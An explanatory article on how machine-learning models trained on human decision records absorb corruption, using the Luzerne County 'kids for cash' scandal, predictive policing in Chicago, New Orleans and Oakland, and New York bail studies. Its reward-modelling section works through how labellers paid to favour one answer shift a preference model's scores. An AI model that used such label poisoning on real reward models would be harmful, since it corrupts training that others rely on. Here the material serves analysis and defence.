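# Learning values from human decision records that contain self-dealing and corruption

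## How machines learn from recorded decisions, and what a corrupt record does to them

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do, or what people want, from records of past human decisions, such as court rulings, permits, arrests and ratings of a chatbot's answers. A decision record contains a human judgment on a case and whatever facts someone wrote down about it. Developers hope that a model trained on enough of these records will learn the intended standard, meaning the rule or purpose behind the decisions, such as the law a judge must apply. But some decision-makers take bribes, steer business to their friends or falsify their files. Their records look much like anyone else's, and a model trained on them may learn the decision-makers' private interests along with the intended standard, or instead of it.

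### The Luzerne County juvenile court

Judge Mark Ciavarella presided over the juvenile court of Luzerne County in northeastern Pennsylvania for more than a decade. He and Michael Conahan, the county's president judge from 2002 through 2006, secretly took money from the builder and a co-owner of two private detention centres. A federal grand jury put the total at more than $2.8 million between June 2000 and January 2007, according to the state's official inquiry, the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010). Conahan closed the county's own detention centre by removing its funding. The county then contracted with the private centres, in one case for about $58 million, and Ciavarella sent children to them.

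The first centre, PA Child Care, opened in early 2003, and until late 2004 the county paid it a daily fee for each child. In 2009 Arthur Grim, the judge whom the Pennsylvania Supreme Court appointed to review the cases, concluded that every child Ciavarella sent there enriched the people who were paying him. Grim's *Third Interim Report and Recommendations of the Special Master* treats this as a plain financial incentive. Pennsylvania's Juvenile Act, however, allows a judge to separate a child from the parents "only when necessary", and then for the shortest time needed. In September and October 2021 a federal judge heard 282 of the former juvenile detainees testify about what had led to their confinement. *Wallace v. Powell*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, lists jaywalking, stealing a Hershey bar and coming home a few minutes after curfew among the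 reasons.

Estimates of how many children and cases were affected differ. The Juvenile Law Center, the Philadelphia law firm that took the matter to the state's Supreme Court, counts more than 2,500 children and 6,000 cases in *Luzerne "Kids for Cash" Scandal*. The commission expected about 4,000 dismissals. In October 2009 the Supreme Court ordered Grim to vacate every finding of delinquency and every consent decree that Ciavarella had entered from January 2003 through May 2008. Grim eventually expunged the records of 2,251 juveniles, according to the center's *In re J.V.R*. A jury convicted Ciavarella in 2011, and an appeals court upheld his 28-year sentence (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Pennsylvania, *U.S. Court Of Appeals Upholds Ciavarella’s Conviction And Sentence*). Conahan received 17½ years, a sentence President Biden commuted in December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer,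 2024).

No one is known to have trained a model on these records, but they make a good example because investigators rarely document misconduct this thoroughly. Suppose the county had bought software in 2007 to recommend what to do with each child, and the vendor had trained it on the court's past cases. The files would have included ages, charges, prior offences, pleas and placements, but nothing about the payments.

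### Three ways of learning from a decision

The simplest method is imitation learning, which trains a model to make the decision a human made in the same situation. The developer supplies pairs, each containing the recorded features of a case (the facts available to the model, usually written x) and the decision that followed. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log P(decision | x) over all the records. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted probabilities approach the frequencies in the records. If a court ordered placement away from home for 60 of every 100 fourteen-year-olds on a first shoplifting charge, the model gives placement a probability of 60 percent, whether or not those decisions were right.

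Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain the recorded decisions. To do this, it needs an assumption about how goals produce choices. A common one is that a person picks option a in case x with probability proportional to exp(βR(x, a)), where R measures how much the person values that option and β how reliably the person acts on those values. The learner then searches for the R that makes the observed choices most probable. Run on Ciavarella's cases, the method would find that the court placed a high value on sending children away, but not why. A judge who believes that detention reforms children and a judge who is paid to fill beds may leave identical files, and a learner that assumes the judge is pursuing the aims of the law would infer that detaining these children is one of those aims. A later theorem shows how general this difficulty is.

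Reward modelling starts from comparisons. A labeller, meaning a person who rates or compares outputs to produce training data, looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r, and developers then use those scores to train another model. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

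P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If options A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the two scores. Training picks the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable.

In an invented example, honest labellers prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points for A. If a fifth of the comparisons come instead from labellers paid to choose B every time, A wins only 72 percent of the comparisons and its lead falls to 0.94. A stays ahead until the paid share passes 44 percent, but the second model's training pushes it much less strongly towards A well before that.

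### Honest error, shared bias and misconduct

Most machine-learning papers use "corruption" for any change that makes a label wrong, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a good deal to someone trying to recover the intended standard.

Honest mistakes are the ordinary kind of error in a decision record. A clerk enters the wrong charge, or a judge mistakes a frightened child for a defiant one. These mistakes tend not to favor any one outcome consistently, and a second person reviewing the same case will often catch them.

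A second reviewer helps less against shared bias, a leaning that many honest decision-makers have in common. Ciavarella called his approach "zero tolerance", and Basil Russin, the county's chief public defender, told the commission that the schools, parents, police and district attorney all loved it. If asked to check a placement, any of them might well have agreed with it in good faith.

Misconduct means making decisions for private gain and against the intended standard. It includes bribery, falsifying records, and self-dealing, which is using a position of trust to benefit oneself or one's associates. Misconduct differs from bias in its motive, which the decision record omits.

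Real court records contain both random and systematic errors. One woman testified to the federal court that when she was sixteen, Ciavarella told her to count the buttons on her blouse and gave her eleven months, one for each button. The sentence was cruel, but it is close to random noise for a learner given her age and driving offence but not the number of buttons. The payments gave the judge a reason to bias his decisions in the same direction in case after case.

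If random errors flip each yes-or-no label with the same probability ε in every case, a true rate p becomes p + ε(1 − 2p). Every rate moves towards one half, but none crosses it as long as ε is below one half, and anyone who knows ε can solve for p. Misconduct favours whoever pays, so the wrong labels add up where random ones would partly cancel. Its rate also varies from case to case with the opportunity and the price, so a single ε cannot correct for it.

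People involved in corruption also work to hide it. Ciavarella received his money through third parties. He later acknowledged concealing the payments because it "wouldn't look good" to take them while sending children to the payer's centre. Some of the deception also reached the case files. Probation officers had children sign waivers of their right to a lawyer before the hearing, so that a file could show a waiver even though Grim found that no unrepresented child had knowingly made one. The chief probation officer, Sandra Brulo, pleaded guilty to altering a record to make her recommendation of detention look like one of probation. A learner would have taken both the waivers and the altered recommendation as facts about the case.

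Unlike typing errors, misconduct changes when somebody starts checking for it. Once the two judges knew that they were under investigation, they met the builder and the co-owner in 2008 to coordinate their stories, according to the case summary in Justia's *United States v. Ciavarella* (2013). The plan failed only because the co-owner was wearing a recording device. A statistical test that catches this year's bribes may therefore miss next year's if the people taking them learn what it detects.

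### What an imitator learns

The effect on imitation learning fits in one line of algebra. Take a yes-or-no decision and let q(x) be the share of yes decisions among all records with recorded features x. Given enough data, q(x) is what the imitator learns. Now divide those records in two. In a share e(x) of them the decision-maker acted for private gain, saying yes at the self-dealing rate s(x). In the remaining share, 1 − e(x), the decision-maker acted honestly and said yes at the rate h(x). Adding up the yes decisions from both groups gives

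q(x) = (1 − e(x))h(x) + e(x)s(x)

or, in another arrangement, q(x) = h(x) + e(x)(s(x) − h(x)). The model's distance from honest practice is the share of corrupt decisions multiplied by the gap between corrupt and honest rates. A bribe for a permit that the firm deserved anyway costs the public something, but it does not shift the model at all.

The formula also shows why a bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem. The records give only one number, q(x), but the right-hand side has three unknowns. A yes rate of 36 percent could come from an honest office that says yes 36 percent of the time, or from an office whose honest rate is 20 percent but which sells a fifth of its decisions and gives every buyer a yes (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36). A million more records would make the 36 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Even a learner that removed every corrupt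 decision would recover only h(x), which is what honest people did, including their errors and shared bias, and not the intended standard.

The harm from e(x) depends heavily on whether the bribes correlate with something in the file. In an invented example, a permit office receives 1,000 weak applications, of which an honest official would approve 30 percent, perhaps for reasons not recorded on the form. Applicants pay bribes on 100 of the 1,000, and a bribe always secures approval. The office approves 370 applications whether or not the bribes correlate with anything in the file.

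In the first version, bribes are uncorrelated with anything in the file, so e is 10 percent everywhere. The model learns an approval rate of 37 percent for every weak application (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1). It therefore rates weak applications a little too highly, but doesn't favor any particular applicant.

In the second version, all 100 bribes come from one firm, Alder Construction, which filed 200 of the weak applications and paid bribes on half of them. The total numbers of bribes and approvals are the same as before. But because the record includes the firm's name, the model learns an approval rate of 65 percent for Alder's weak applications (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1) and the honest rate of 30 percent for everyone else's.

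| Weak applications (invented figures) | Share with a bribe | Learned approval rate | Most likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest office | 0% | 30% | Refuse |
| Scattered bribes, any applicant | 10% | 37% | Refuse |
| One firm pays: Alder | 50% | 65% | Approve |
| One firm pays: all others | 0% | 30% | Refuse |

The last column matters because many systems output only the most likely decision, so a probability of approval above 50 percent becomes a yes and one below it becomes a no. When the bribes are scattered, the model refuses all the weak applications. This removes the effect of the bribes, but it also removes the 300 approvals that an honest official would have granted. In the Alder case, the model shows more favouritism than the corrupt officials did. They still refused Alder 70 times out of 200, while the model never refuses Alder and never approves anyone else.

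Fewer bribes are needed to flip the most likely decision to approval when the honest approval rate is already close to one half. At an honest rate of 30 percent, bribes have to cover about 29 percent of a firm's weak applications. At 45 percent, scattered bribes on a tenth of applications are enough, because they raise the approval rate to 50.5 percent (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1), and the model then approves every such application from anyone. This is a realistic possibility because bribes are easiest to explain away in borderline cases.

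Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same mixture but interprets it as the office's goals. Under the choice rule above, with β set to 1, the value of approving over refusing is the logarithm of the odds of approval. This value is +0.62 for a weak application from Alder and −0.85 for a weak application from anyone else. The learner would infer that the office has a goal of approving Alder's weak applications.

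Deleting the firm's name turns the second version back into the first, as long as the firm can't be identified by its address, telephone number or usual architect. But it also removes the column where an auditor would have noticed Alder.

### A county with one judge

Luzerne's juvenile court had no equivalent of the permit office's other applicants, whose treatment showed what honest practice looked like. Ciavarella heard the cases and had a financial interest throughout the years in question, and no other judge at the court was deciding similar cases. The county's data therefore never showed h(x) by itself for any kind of child.

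The courts did not separate the two parts afterwards either. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that it could have no confidence in any of his juvenile cases from the period, regardless of whether the child had a lawyer or went to a centre that was paying him. That is a sound basis for vacating convictions, but it leaves a learner with no labels showing which decisions the money changed. Because the court dismissed the cases for good, no other judge reheard them, so there is also no clean reference set, a smaller group of cases with labels known to be right.

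A fair comparison required data from outside the county. The commission found that Ciavarella sent 330 juveniles into placement in 2003, twice the statewide average. Luzerne had less than 3 percent of Pennsylvania's population but 22 percent of its juvenile placements. In 2007 he placed 219, a fifth of the state's total. Under his successor, David Lupas, the number was 65 as of October 2009.

The figures on lawyers were starker still. The commission gives these rates at which juveniles gave up the right to one:

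| Year | Ciavarella's court | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.8% | 7.4% |
| 2003 | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| 2004 | 50.2% | 4.8% |

A state agency, the Juvenile Court Judges' Commission, had the underlying data all along. Its annual reports left out the waiver rates, and it calculated them only when the Juvenile Law Center asked in 2008. The placement figures drew attention earlier, in 2005, when Phyllis Mundy, a state legislator from the county, asked about the county's high placement rates and costs. The agency's director, James Anderson, compiled a comparison and telephoned Ciavarella, who told him that the children he placed needed to be placed. Anderson later testified that other counties had high rates too and that the numbers had not seemed alarming. To evaluate Ciavarella's decisions, he said, his staff would have needed to know, for each case, the charges, the child's prior record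 and the alternatives to placement that the court had considered.

He had a point, since more serious cases can give a county a higher placement rate. In the formula, that is a difference in x, and we can learn about e only by comparing cases with the same x. The raw gap also doesn't isolate the effect of the payments. Ciavarella's placement rate was above the state's from 1999, about four years before PA Child Care opened, and he continued to use many other institutions after it opened. Some of the excess came from the zero-tolerance policy, which was popular in the county. The published rates can't show how much of it the payments added, though one placement officer testified that when the centre opened, Brulo told him to "just fill the beds".

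Training on statewide data would have changed what a model learned, and the effect would have depended on whether the data included the county. If it did, the model would have learned a harsher rule for Luzerne's children, like the one for Alder. If it did not, more than a fifth of the model's examples of placement in 2003 would still have come from Ciavarella's courtroom, and the model would have treated children in Pittsburgh and Philadelphia somewhat more harshly as a result. Nobody can observe how a child Ciavarella sent away would have fared at home, so a developer could not easily avoid these problems by training on the children's outcomes instead of the judge's decisions. Researchers call this gap in the data the selective labels problem, and it is central to the study of bail.

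## Predictive policing in Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County

Several American police departments supplied their records to forecasting software around the time that investigators found them breaking the law, whereas no model is known to have been trained on Luzerne's records. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, or who will be involved in it as victim or offender, and it learns mainly from past police records. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) searched for places where the use of such software overlapped with documented police wrongdoing, and their paper, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, is still the fullest account of real systems built on records of this kind.

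"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" identifies 13 jurisdictions where public documents showed that a police force had developed or used a predictive system around the time covered by an official investigation, a court-monitored settlement or a consent decree (a reform agreement that a judge enforces). Each of those proceedings had found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. Records from the period of illegal policing were available to the software in nine jurisdictions, and the evidence was unclear in the other four. Because the paper selected places with known violations, its sample can't show how common the problem is among American police forces generally.

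### Falsified records and biased stops

The study uses "dirty data" for any record that corrupt, biased or unlawful practices produced or influenced. The term covers both planted drugs and racially skewed street stops, although the two have different motives and cause different errors in the data.

New York has the clearest examples of falsification for personal advancement. More than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to show lower crime every year had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. At the same time, officers had arrest and summons quotas, and a former narcotics detective testified that his squad had fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet them. In Baltimore, members of an elite gun unit robbed residents of cash, and federal investigations also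 found planted evidence and false reports. All of this is misconduct in the sense used here. The Justice Department also found false reports in Chicago, where video contradicted officers' written accounts of their own use of force. Some of these reports probably count as misconduct too, because an officer who lies to avoid discipline benefits from the lie, though not financially.

In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. Officers and their leaders had often expressed their views of Latino residents in public. The stops were closer to shared bias than to self-dealing, because they followed the office's own policy and didn't need to enrich anyone. The record of a biased stop can also be accurate in every detail, even though the officer was wrong to choose that driver.

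These practices can push a forecast in opposite directions. Planted drugs and biased stops make a neighbourhood look more criminal than it is, while commanders who talk victims out of making complaints make it look safer. If a department does all of these, the software receives only their combined effect.

### From the records to the software

The link between corrupt police records and predictive policing is strongest in Chicago. From 2012 the city's police used the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of becoming a victim or offender in a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from police data, including a person's age at latest arrest and past arrests for violence, weapons and, in one version, narcotics. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive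 Risk Models* (2020), the model treated an arrest as proof of the offence, even if prosecutors never filed charges or a court acquitted the person. A false arrest could therefore raise a score as much as a valid one. Fifty-six percent of the city's Black men under thirty had a score.

The sources disagree about who was on the list. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than a third of the people on it had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. The inspector general states that everyone with a score had been arrested at least once in the preceding four years. Both could be right if the analysis included only the kinds of arrest that the model counted.

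The evidence from New Orleans is good but less direct. The data-mining firm Palantir began supplying the city with free software in 2012, a year after the Justice Department had reported unlawful stops, searches and arrests going back to 2005. Officers had sometimes fabricated evidence against transgender residents. City officials' slides show that the software drew on police reports, calls for service and the cards officers fill in after street encounters. "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records first. It also notes that the people the system picked out were overwhelmingly young Black men, the group that the police had targeted, but concedes that there may be other explanations. A system that correctly identified the people most at risk of being shot might have produced a similar list.

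Maricopa County is the weakest of the three cases. The sheriff's office had no known predictive system. Four cities in the county used or tried one, and at least two of them, Mesa and Glendale, shared data with the sheriff through a regional platform called AZ Link. Mesa signed a three-year contract with the software company PredPol in 2016. Nobody has confirmed that the sheriff's records reached PredPol, and the study's appendix marks the link as unclear.

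The study establishes an overlap in time and place, and it shows that Chicago's arrest data fed directly into the scores. It does not measure how much the tainted records changed any prediction. Measuring that would require identifying those records, retraining a system without them, and comparing the results. For the mixture formula, neither the share of corrupt decisions nor their distance from honest practice is known for any of the three places. There is even less evidence about private gain, because the official findings there mostly concern force and discrimination. New York comes closest to combining private gain with predictive policing, since a 2015 trial of a program called HunchLab used the department's historical crime data. Even there, the study doesn't show that the data included the falsified entries.

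### How patrols feed the model

Police forecasts help create the next batch of data, whereas a court's past decisions stay the same whatever a model later learns from them. The software ranks districts by recorded crime, and the department sends more patrols to those at the top. Officers there record the offences they come across, while similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded unless a resident calls. When the new records enter the training data, the top districts appear to have more crime than before.

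PredPol's published model has this property because its only input is recorded incidents. It borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The predicted rate in region r at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the region's background rate and the sum runs over earlier incidents at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. An invented incident raises it exactly as much as a real one.

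*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a town has one patrol car and two districts with the same amount of crime. The urn starts with 60 red balls for past records in district A and 40 black balls for those in district B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the car to that district and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, which happens on one visit in ten, the department adds another ball of that colour.

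Over 1,000 days the car visits A about 600 times and finds 60 crimes, and visits B about 400 times and finds 40. The urn now holds 120 red balls and 80 black ones, so A still gets 60 percent of the patrols. Chance will change this share a little, but nothing corrects it towards the true 50 percent. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. In this example it would most likely be between 50 and 70 percent.

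The result is more extreme if the districts differ even slightly. If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, though this can take a very long time. The table shows the average path of an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour.

| Share of patrols sent to B | Total records in the urn (approximate) |
|---|---|
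| 50% (start) | 200 |
| 52.4% (B's true share of crime) | 545 |
| 60% | 14,400 |
| 75% | 24 million |
| 90% | 3.5 trillion |

The model passes the correct split of patrols early and keeps going, but the process would take longer to finish than any police department would last. The feedback loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more and when the software discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using the two Oakland regions with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on drug-use estimates, the busier region should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, with each ball having a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, that region's share converged on 100 percent.

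To correct this, they also propose discarding more of the crimes found in places where police go more often. In the 60–40 example, the department would keep 40 percent of the crimes found in A and 60 percent of those in B. That leaves 24 from each, which is the right ratio.

As the authors acknowledge, the correction works only if officers' discoveries track the true crime rate. It adjusts for where police went but not for crimes they invented. If both districts have a true rate of 10 percent, but officers in A invent a crime on two visits in a hundred to fill a quota, the corrected model would learn a ratio of 12 to 10 and send 55 percent of patrols to A. Without the correction, the invented crimes would eventually draw every patrol there.

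### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures come from an earlier experiment by Lum and Isaac (2016), who ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. In *To predict and serve?* they compare those records with an estimate of drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

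For each day of 2011, the algorithm chose places for extra patrols. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by raising recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places grew over the year.

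The 20 percent figure was an assumption, and no police force acted on these forecasts. The experiment tested uneven enforcement, a systematic distortion. It did not include random errors or officers falsifying records for gain.

### What the vendors say

PredPol replied that it would never have used such data. A spokesman said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not predict drug offences because they "can be selectively enforced". It also left out traffic citations and said that it relied mainly on victims' reports of what happened, where and when. HunchLab's makers likewise preferred calls for service from the public when forecasting minor disorder.

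The reply has some merit, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the urn model gives reports and police discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 60 percent of patrols to the busier Oakland region. That is still above the correct 57 percent, but far below 100 percent. However, their calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

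Richardson and colleagues dispute that assumption. The Justice Department estimates that victims report less than half of violent crimes to the police, and people who distrust the police report less. Callers have biases too, and some have called the police on Black families holding a barbecue. The police then decide whether to record an incident as a crime and how to classify it. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. PredPol worked with the department, but Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether it received those records.

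New York's history makes the vendors' position harder to defend on misconduct. Leaving out drug arrests removes those based on planted drugs, but commanders who wanted better statistics interfered with victims' complaints, which the vendors regard as clean.

PredPol's founders later found in their own Los Angeles research that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots, according to The Markup (2021). That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show that either sent patrols to the right places, since analysts often work from the same records as the software.

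In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answers more broadly that the argument applies to any police data that fail to represent crime, whatever the offence or company. Richardson and colleagues also doubt that vendors could fix the data by deleting the bad records, because departments have little reason to point them out, nobody has a method for spotting them as they arrive, and deletion cannot add complaints that were never filed.

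### What became of the systems

Chicago shut down its scoring program on November 1, 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General judged the scores unreliable, partly because nobody had updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some of the underlying files showed people committing crimes after their recorded dates of death.

New Orleans ended its Palantir contract in 2018, after an outcry over its secrecy. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the city council banned predictive policing in December 2020. The ban covers software that predicts perpetrators, victims, or the places and frequency of future crime, but not software that only displays past statistics. In 2022 the council partly reversed the same ordinance's limits on facial recognition and cellphone surveillance (Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition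 Use for Cops* (2022)).

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It doesn't similarly ban forecasts of where crime will occur. In the United States, the rules depend largely on the city or state, and police use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it, as Watford (2026) describes in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*.

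Federal agencies have meanwhile started using new kinds of data. According to Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), the Border Patrol uses AI to scan licence-plate records and flag "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can stop the vehicles. The Department of Homeland Security has also given its predictive policing units citizens' bank records to help choose which drivers to pull over (Techdirt, *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers*, 2026).

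Fewer rules cover the training records than the software. None of the legal agreements that Richardson and colleagues reviewed restricted later use of data from the years of unlawful policing. In Britain, the campaign group Liberty is petitioning for binding limits on what police can feed into AI systems (*Demand Limits on Police AI*).

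## Bail decisions in New York City: learning from outcomes instead of judgments

An arrest record mixes what a person did with what an officer chose to do about it. In bail records, the official's decision is easier to separate from the defendant's conduct. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. If the defendant goes home, the court later records whether they return to court. A developer can therefore train a model to predict whether defendants will return, rather than what the judge will decide.

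Learning from outcomes is attractive when misconduct is a concern, because a bribe can change who goes home but doesn't directly change who turns up in court. New York suits this approach unusually well because, at the time of the main study, state law required judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the intended standard was a prediction. In Luzerne, the legal standard was whether it was necessary to separate a child from the parents, which no later event in the child's file could settle.

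### The outcomes nobody sees

Write Y = 1 if a defendant would miss a court date after being released, D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and X for the recorded features. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for everyone with those features. But the court has outcomes only for the people who went home, so the model learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). The two are related by

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

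The files supply everything on the right except the last factor, the risk among people the judge kept in jail. This gap is called the selective labels problem. Judges see more than the file. If they used only the recorded features, released and jailed defendants with the same X would be alike on average, and the problem would disappear.

In an invented example, 1,000 defendants have identical files, but 400 of them have a relative in the courtroom who will vouch for them. If released, 10 percent of those 400 would miss court, compared with 40 percent of the other 600, so the true risk for the whole group is 28 percent. An honest judge releases the 400 and jails the rest. Only the released defendants have outcomes to learn from, so the model learns a risk of 10 percent.

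Now suppose that 100 of the 600 buy their release. The effect on the model depends on who they are.

| Who buys release (invented figures) | Released | Missed court | Learned risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 40 | 10% | 28% |
| People like the rest of the 600 | 500 | 80 | 16% | 28% |
| People who plan to flee | 500 | 120 | 24% | 28% |
| Settled people with money | 500 | 45 | 9% | 28% |

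In two of these cases, bribery brings the estimate closer to the truth, because it adds outcomes for people an honest judge would have jailed. When the defendants who pay bribes are settled people who would nearly all have returned to court anyway, bribery moves the estimate further from the truth. A developer can't rely on the improvement, because the files don't show which case applies.

Training on outcomes has a clearer advantage when the bribes correlate with something in the file. Suppose the 100 people who plan to flee all hire the same lawyer, who has no other clients in the group. A model trained on outcomes gives that lawyer's clients a risk of 80 percent and everyone else 10 percent (the true figure is 22 percent). In the same files, the court released all of the lawyer's clients and 44 percent of the others, so a model trained to imitate the court's decisions would recommend releasing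 the lawyer's clients, whom the first model would jail.

Payments for detention, as in Luzerne, cause a different problem by removing outcomes from the data. If a judge takes money to jail half of the 400 people with relatives in court, chosen at random, the model still learns a risk of 10 percent, but from 200 people instead of 400. If the judge jails everybody with a certain kind of file, the model has no outcomes for them at all. Standard corrections for missing data assume that every person had some chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people whom humans find easiest to turn down never enter the labelled data. They propose learning from the experts' agreement in such cases, which again requires honest experts.

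### Lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this approach to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The model used information available to the judge, such as the current charge and prior record. They then tested it on defendants left out of the training data.

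The model predicted that the 1 percent of defendants it rated riskiest had a 62.6 percent chance of missing court, yet judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent committed new crimes.

This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk. They may have known it and required a high risk before jailing anyone. To find out, the team relied on what economists call quasi-random assignment: a defendant's judge depends on who happens to be working that day. Within the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, the defendants' recorded features showed no relation to how lenient their judge was. Lenient and strict judges therefore hear comparable cases, so a strict judge's extra detentions must come from the kind of people a lenient judge releases.

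If a strict judge and a lenient judge both rank defendants by risk, the strict one should first jail the riskiest of the defendants the lenient one would release. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have reached their higher jailing rate by detaining everyone in the riskiest 12 percent. Only 33.2 percent of the people they jailed beyond the most lenient fifth's rate came from that group.

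Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. If they had detained defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only 6.3 points, or a 32.9 percent reduction by raising it the full 13. This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes because it only moves people from release to jail, and the court knows what those people did while free.

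A policy of releasing people strictly by predicted risk is harder to evaluate, because it would also free some defendants whom judges jailed and whose outcomes were therefore not observed. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed those outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded features. They used separate random parts of the data for training, imputation and testing to avoid overstating the model's performance. In the version published in 2018, the simulated policy cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in missed dates. The policy could achieve gains while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

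Imputation assumes that released and jailed people with the same file behave alike. In the invented example, it would assign the jailed defendants a risk of 9 to 24 percent, depending on who bought their release. Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that the researchers could not. They also found the same pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where they predicted rearrest as well as flight. Their study examined the errors and inconsistencies of real judges but did not look for self-dealing.

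### Contraction

The same fact about lenient judges provides a general way to test a model without imputing missing outcomes. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this method contraction and try it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Contraction starts with the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the fewest missing outcomes. Suppose this judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 150 miss court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 comparable cases and releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. To see how a model would do at the stricter judge's release rate, the researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and moves the top 100 into jail. If 55 of those 100 had missed court, 95 failures remain. The model's failure rate is 9.5 percent of all cases, against 12 percent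 for the stricter judge. (The figures are invented.)

This calculation counts only failures that the court observed. But the researcher can't use it to test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. The method also works best if the model agrees with that judge about the 100 people the judge jailed, since nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Finally, the whole estimate depends on one judge's caseload, which may be small.

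A judge who sells releases might well be the most lenient on the court. As long as the judges' caseloads are comparable, the bought releases only add outcomes that would otherwise be missing. They become a problem if the payments also affect which judge hears a case.

### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model on the same features to predict whether the judge would release the defendant. They then ranked defendants by predicted chance of release and simulated releasing them in that order, which produced a "predicted judge". The predicted judge beat the real judges by a wide margin, even though the real judges could see everything in the file and had other information as well.

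This happens because the imitator learns an average for each kind of file, and so drops whatever made a judge treat two identical files differently. Those differences were mostly noise, perhaps from the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. If they had reflected useful private information, dropping them would have made the predictions worse. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) likewise describes judges who treat similar cases differently from one day to the next. Averaging would also remove Ciavarella's sentence of one month for every button on a girl's blouse.

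Scattered bribes disappear too, at least from the ranking. If the same share e of defendants in every group buys a release that the judge always grants, the earlier mixture formula becomes

q(x) = (1 − e)h(x) + e

The recorded release rate q therefore rises whenever the honest rate h does, so the groups stay in the same order. A rule that releases a fixed number of people in that order picks the same groups as it would after training on honest decisions. This is better than the result for the permit office, where a fixed cut-off of 50 percent could turn scattered bribes into blanket approvals.

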